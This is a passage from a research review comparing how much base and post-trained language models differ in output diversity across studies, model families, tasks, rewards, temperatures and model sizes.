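| Experiment | Task | Base models | Measure | Result after tuning | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | Stories from prompts | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo, OLMo 2 | Vendi Scores | Less varied in all five | No |
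| Li and colleagues | Continuing published stories | Olmo 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 | Variance in style | Less varied in Olmo 3 and Gemma 3, mixed in Qwen2.5, more varied in Llama 3.1 | No |
| *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | Stories with a fixed opening | Qwen2.5, Llama 3 | Variety of plot and setting labels | Less varied in both | No |
| West and Potts | Four-line poems | Llama 3.1 | Originality | Base model wrote the top poem on all four topics | Yes |
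| *Verbalized Sampling* | Continuing poems | Llama 3.1 | Embedding distance | Less varied | No |
| Mohammadi | Invented customers | Llama 2 | Counts and clusters | Less varied | No |
| Padmakumar and He | Essays written with a model's help | GPT-3 | Similarity of key points | Less varied | No |
| Karouzos and colleagues | 15 tasks | Olmo 3 | Embedding distance | Less varied on all 15 | No |
| Shypula and colleagues | Stories and programs | Llama 2, Llama 3.1 | Distance, with and without quality | Less varied unweighted, more varied weighted | No |
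| Lake and colleagues | Advice and controversial questions | Llama 2 | Word overlap | Less varied | No |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Explanations of answers | Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 | Word overlap | Less varied in all three | No |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | General instructions | OLMo 2 | Unpredictability given the other answers | Less varied | No |
| Parikh | One-word answers | Olmo 3.1 | Share of the favourite answer | Less varied | No |

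The table leaves out four experiments that didn't directly compare the variety of base and tuned models. Kirk et al. and Murthy et al. compared tuned models with each other, and Hamilton and Mimno tested only tuned models. Fortier et al. mainly tested base models with different prompts.

### Counting model families

The thirteen experiments provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because twelve of them use a Llama or OLMo model. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), a newer comparison, also includes Llama 3.1 8B, along with Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Researchers have good reasons to choose Llama and OLMo, since Meta and the Allen Institute for AI release the base versions. But any peculiarity of Llama or OLMo would affect most of the evidence. Several experiments also take their story prompts from the same Reddit dataset.

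Counting the developers of the base models gives a better idea of how widely each finding holds.

| Finding | Developers of the base models |
|---|---|
| Repeated stories become more alike in meaning | Five: Google, Meta, Mistral AI, the Allen Institute, Alibaba |
| Repeated answers share more of their wording | The same five |
| DPO reduces variety further after SFT | Two: the Allen Institute, Meta |
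| Tuned models are more varied after weighting for quality | One: Meta |
| Readers find the base model's poems more original | One: Meta |
| Correct answers become more alike | One: the Allen Institute |

The first finding is therefore well established, at least for English and for the embeddings and labels that researchers have used. The third finding rests on less evidence than the table suggests, because the Allen Institute did the tuning in most of those experiments. This includes experiments where the base model came from Meta, since the institute also develops Tulu 3.

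### Six families with one story per prompt

Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, OLMo, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Falcon. Each model wrote one story per Reddit prompt, so the scores measure diversity across prompts. They measured grammatical variety by parsing each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and averaging the distances between trees.

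In all six families, the tuned version used more varied words but less varied grammar and meaning. The drop was larger for grammar than for meaning.

They also tested OLMo at each training stage and found that SFT had little effect on any of the three measures. DPO then made the words more varied and the grammar less varied. The SFT result is the clearest evidence against a large effect of SFT, and it seems to conflict with the result for Olmo 3, where SFT caused most of the loss.

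The different measures may explain much of the conflict, because an across-prompt score can't detect repeated answers to the same prompt. The semantic score also compares individual sentences, so it could miss similar plots. The training data also differed. OLMo's SFT used the second Tulu dataset, while Olmo 3's Think models were trained on millions of answers from two reasoning models.

### Too much variety as well as too little

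Being less varied than the base model isn't necessarily a fault, because the base model may have been too varied for the purpose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses human answers as the standard instead. Its measure starts from the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, which the researchers call the collision probability. They divide the model's figure by the human one:

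```
R = Σ q_i² / Σ p_i²     (q = the model's share for answer i, p = the human share)
```

Suppose people split 50%, 30% and 20% between three answers. Two people chosen at random give the same answer 38% of the time. Two responses from a model that splits 80%, 15% and 5% match 66.5% of the time, so R, the model's rate divided by the human rate, is 1.75 and the model is too narrow. A model that gives each answer equally often has an R of 0.88, so it is too varied.

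Four small tuned models, two from Google and two from Alibaba, answered multiple-choice questions from three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the comparison used only groups in which at least 60 people had answered the question. Three of the models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on every survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Fewer examples could make the match worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling.

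On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than humans did, and both Google models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. However, the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of Qwen's extra variety may have come from incorrect programs.

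The study also explains why a small dataset can narrow a model even if the data are unbiased. Suppose the true split is 50/50, and training on small samples produces a 70/30 model half the time and a 30/70 model the other half. The average across models is still 50/50, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time instead of 50%. Systematic errors can make a model either less varied or more varied. For example, a model that starts with nearly equal probabilities for every answer is too varied until it learns which answers are common.

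Both problems should shrink with enough data. The researchers prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution is from the human one. A model that fits human answers closely enough must therefore also match their variety.

All four models had already been through post-training, so the study can't show how tuning changed their base models. It does show that further SFT doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. It's unknown whether the same amount of data would be enough for stories, because a story has far more possible versions than a survey question has answers.

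### Summaries after different kinds of training

A second test, from January 2026, varied the preference-tuning method while keeping the base model the same. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write summaries. They used four methods besides DPO:

- PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF
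- GRPO, which compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt
- KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad
- ORPO, which combines training on good answers with training on preferences.

The table gives diversity as mean embedding distance, measured on 500 news articles with 16 summaries of each at a temperature of 1.0. In the first three rows, the preference data came from Reddit. In the last row, the preferred summaries at both stages came from a larger tuned Llama model.

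| Data for SFT | SFT only | KTO | GRPO | ORPO | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| News summaries | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| News summaries by a larger model | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the method made a large difference. KTO kept most of the variety and still improved the summaries. With another model as judge, the SFT model's news summaries beat the human references 36% of the time, KTO's 51% and DPO's 58%. KTO therefore achieved about two thirds of DPO's gain with less than a quarter of DPO's loss of variety. But KTO's learning rate was less than a tenth of DPO's, which may explain some of the difference.

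The model in the second row may have kept its variety because preference tuning barely changed it. This is a simpler explanation than SFT on news protecting the model from later loss. DPO raised the win rate on news only from 55% to 57%, compared with a rise of 22 points after SFT on Reddit. When SFT used both kinds of summary, DPO again reduced the distance, from 0.31 to 0.21.

The experiment has no diversity score for the base model, so we can't tell how much variety SFT had already removed. Less variety may also be an improvement here, since the models in the first row had learned to summarise Reddit posts and may have made more errors on news.

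### Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 on four tasks

In the third test, from October 2026, Sumita and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were translation, summaries, stories from Reddit prompts, and dialogue. For each task, every model answered 500 inputs ten times each at a temperature of 1.0. None of the prompts used a chat template.

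They also built hybrid models by combining layers from the base and tuned models in each pair. Semantic diversity generally fell from the base model's level towards the tuned model's as more layers came from the tuned model. The loss therefore seems to occur in both families even without a chat template.

Results for lexical diversity, measured by the overlap between the ten answers, were less consistent. The study charts quality against diversity for translation and summaries, and each model's area starts at a corner set by the lower of the base and tuned scores on each axis. The Qwen base model had better quality than the tuned version, so if its wording had also been more varied, its area would have been above zero. The reported area is 0.00, so the tuned version's wording must have been at least about as varied. For Llama 2, the areas imply that tuning reduced both kinds of diversity.

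### Type of task

Karouzos and colleagues provide the best comparison between tasks because they tested the same Olmo 3 models on all 15. The final Think model kept 62% of the base model's embedding distance on geometry problems, but only 20% on XSum, a set of news summaries.

Broad task categories don't predict the loss of variety well. The final Instruct model kept 59% of its variety on summaries of Reddit posts and 18% on XSum, although both are summarisation tasks. In mathematics, more variety survived on harder problems. After SFT, the Think model kept 36% on school word problems, of which it solved 92%, and 54% on geometry, of which it solved 50%. Some of the variety in geometry must have come from wrong answers.

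These are correlations, because the tasks differ in difficulty, length and many other ways at once. The range of fiction tasks is also narrow. Li and colleagues note that they did not test genre fiction, novels or stories in other languages.

### Breadth of training data

There is good experimental evidence that training data affects output diversity. In a controlled test, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* used SFT to train a 2.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic short stories. It kept the number of stories at about 200,000 and varied the number of topics, using 5, 14 or 48 in equal shares. A second version varied the persona attached to the stories. In both, narrower training data led to narrower output. A language model assigned the labels, and a topic label doesn't capture a whole plot, but this design isolates the effect of breadth better than any of the other experiments.

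The same study found that more post-training examples made the output less varied, whereas in the survey experiment more examples brought variety closer to the human level. The two results are compatible because SFT moves the variety of a model's output towards that of its training data, which is low for a typical set of assistant answers and higher for answers from many people.

In a second experiment, on news summaries, the distance after SFT alone was 0.30 for a model trained on human summaries and 0.07 for one trained on a larger model's summaries. About 10% of summaries by models trained on the larger model's text opened with "The article discusses" and ended with what the article recommends. This pattern appeared in about 10.5% of the larger model's own summaries and 0.2% of human ones.

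The evidence from Olmo 3 is only correlational. The Instruct line had more varied SFT data and lost its variety later, but it ended about as narrow as the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data may slow the loss without changing how much diversity is left at the end.

### Kind of reward

Karouzos and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base model, comparing different rewards. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's average distance, while a model rewarded for code kept 88%. They conclude that more specific rewards narrow a model more.

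Much of that difference comes from one unusual task, CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a program will return. On that task, the distance for the instruction-following model rose from 0.239 to 0.491. Without it, the model kept about 93% of the base model's distance, compared with 89% for the code model. A second code model, which Karouzos and colleagues describe as having trained for more steps, kept 98% on general instructions, while the first kept only 56%. Two training runs with the same kind of reward can therefore differ more than the averages for different rewards.

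Every run started from the same base model, so the comparison is an experiment, but it has too few runs to rank the rewards. The summary experiment shows that the choice of preference-tuning method can matter a great deal, although the methods also differed in their training settings.

### Prompt format and temperature

Experiments by Yun et al. and Peeperkorn et al. showed that the chat template usually reduces variety but accounts for only part of the loss.

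Experiments that directly varied temperature have also produced apparently conflicting results. Guo and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1.2 in six tuned models and found that word variety increased, but semantic diversity showed no consistent trend. Sumita and colleagues found that a higher temperature generally increased both kinds of diversity in translations and summaries.

The first result is weak evidence about repeated answers to the same prompt. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so those answers are essentially identical. Guo and colleagues' semantic scores at 0 were still close to those at higher temperatures because the scores compared sentences from stories about different premises. Raising the temperature does give more varied answers to someone who asks the same question many times, but Sumita and colleagues found that quality stayed fairly stable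 up to a temperature of 1.0 and dropped sharply beyond it.

### Model size

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. This held for Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and for Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion, except that Llama's variety stayed about the same at every size when the prompt asked for several different stories at once. NoveltyBench likewise found that larger tuned models mostly gave fewer distinct answers.

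These comparisons are correlational, because developers may tune their large and small models differently. The same study includes a more controlled test, in which the researchers trained three models and tuned them all on the same SFT data. The score is the average entropy of eight story labels.

| Parameters | Base | After SFT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
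| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

The smallest model lost the least diversity, but the largest lost less than the middle one and had the most varied stories after tuning. This is only weak evidence that size itself makes the loss worse, and results from three small models can't establish whether it does in large ones.

Model size also had no clear effect on across-prompt diversity. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that word variety increased with size while semantic diversity stayed level.

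### Choice of measure

The choice of measure can hide or even reverse a finding of narrowing, though it doesn't cause the narrowing itself. For example, Kirk and colleagues would have missed the very large loss of diversity in their biggest OPT model if they had collected only one summary per post.

Lexical diversity scores that pool all the words rose after tuning in the six model families Guo and colleagues studied and in Olmo 3's stories. Lexical scores that compare one answer with another mostly showed a loss of diversity, though Qwen 2.5 was an exception in the October experiment.

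Even for a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, different measures of diversity support opposite conclusions about the effect of tuning. After tuning, its stories from the same prompt had lower Vendi Scores, but its continuations of published stories varied more in style.
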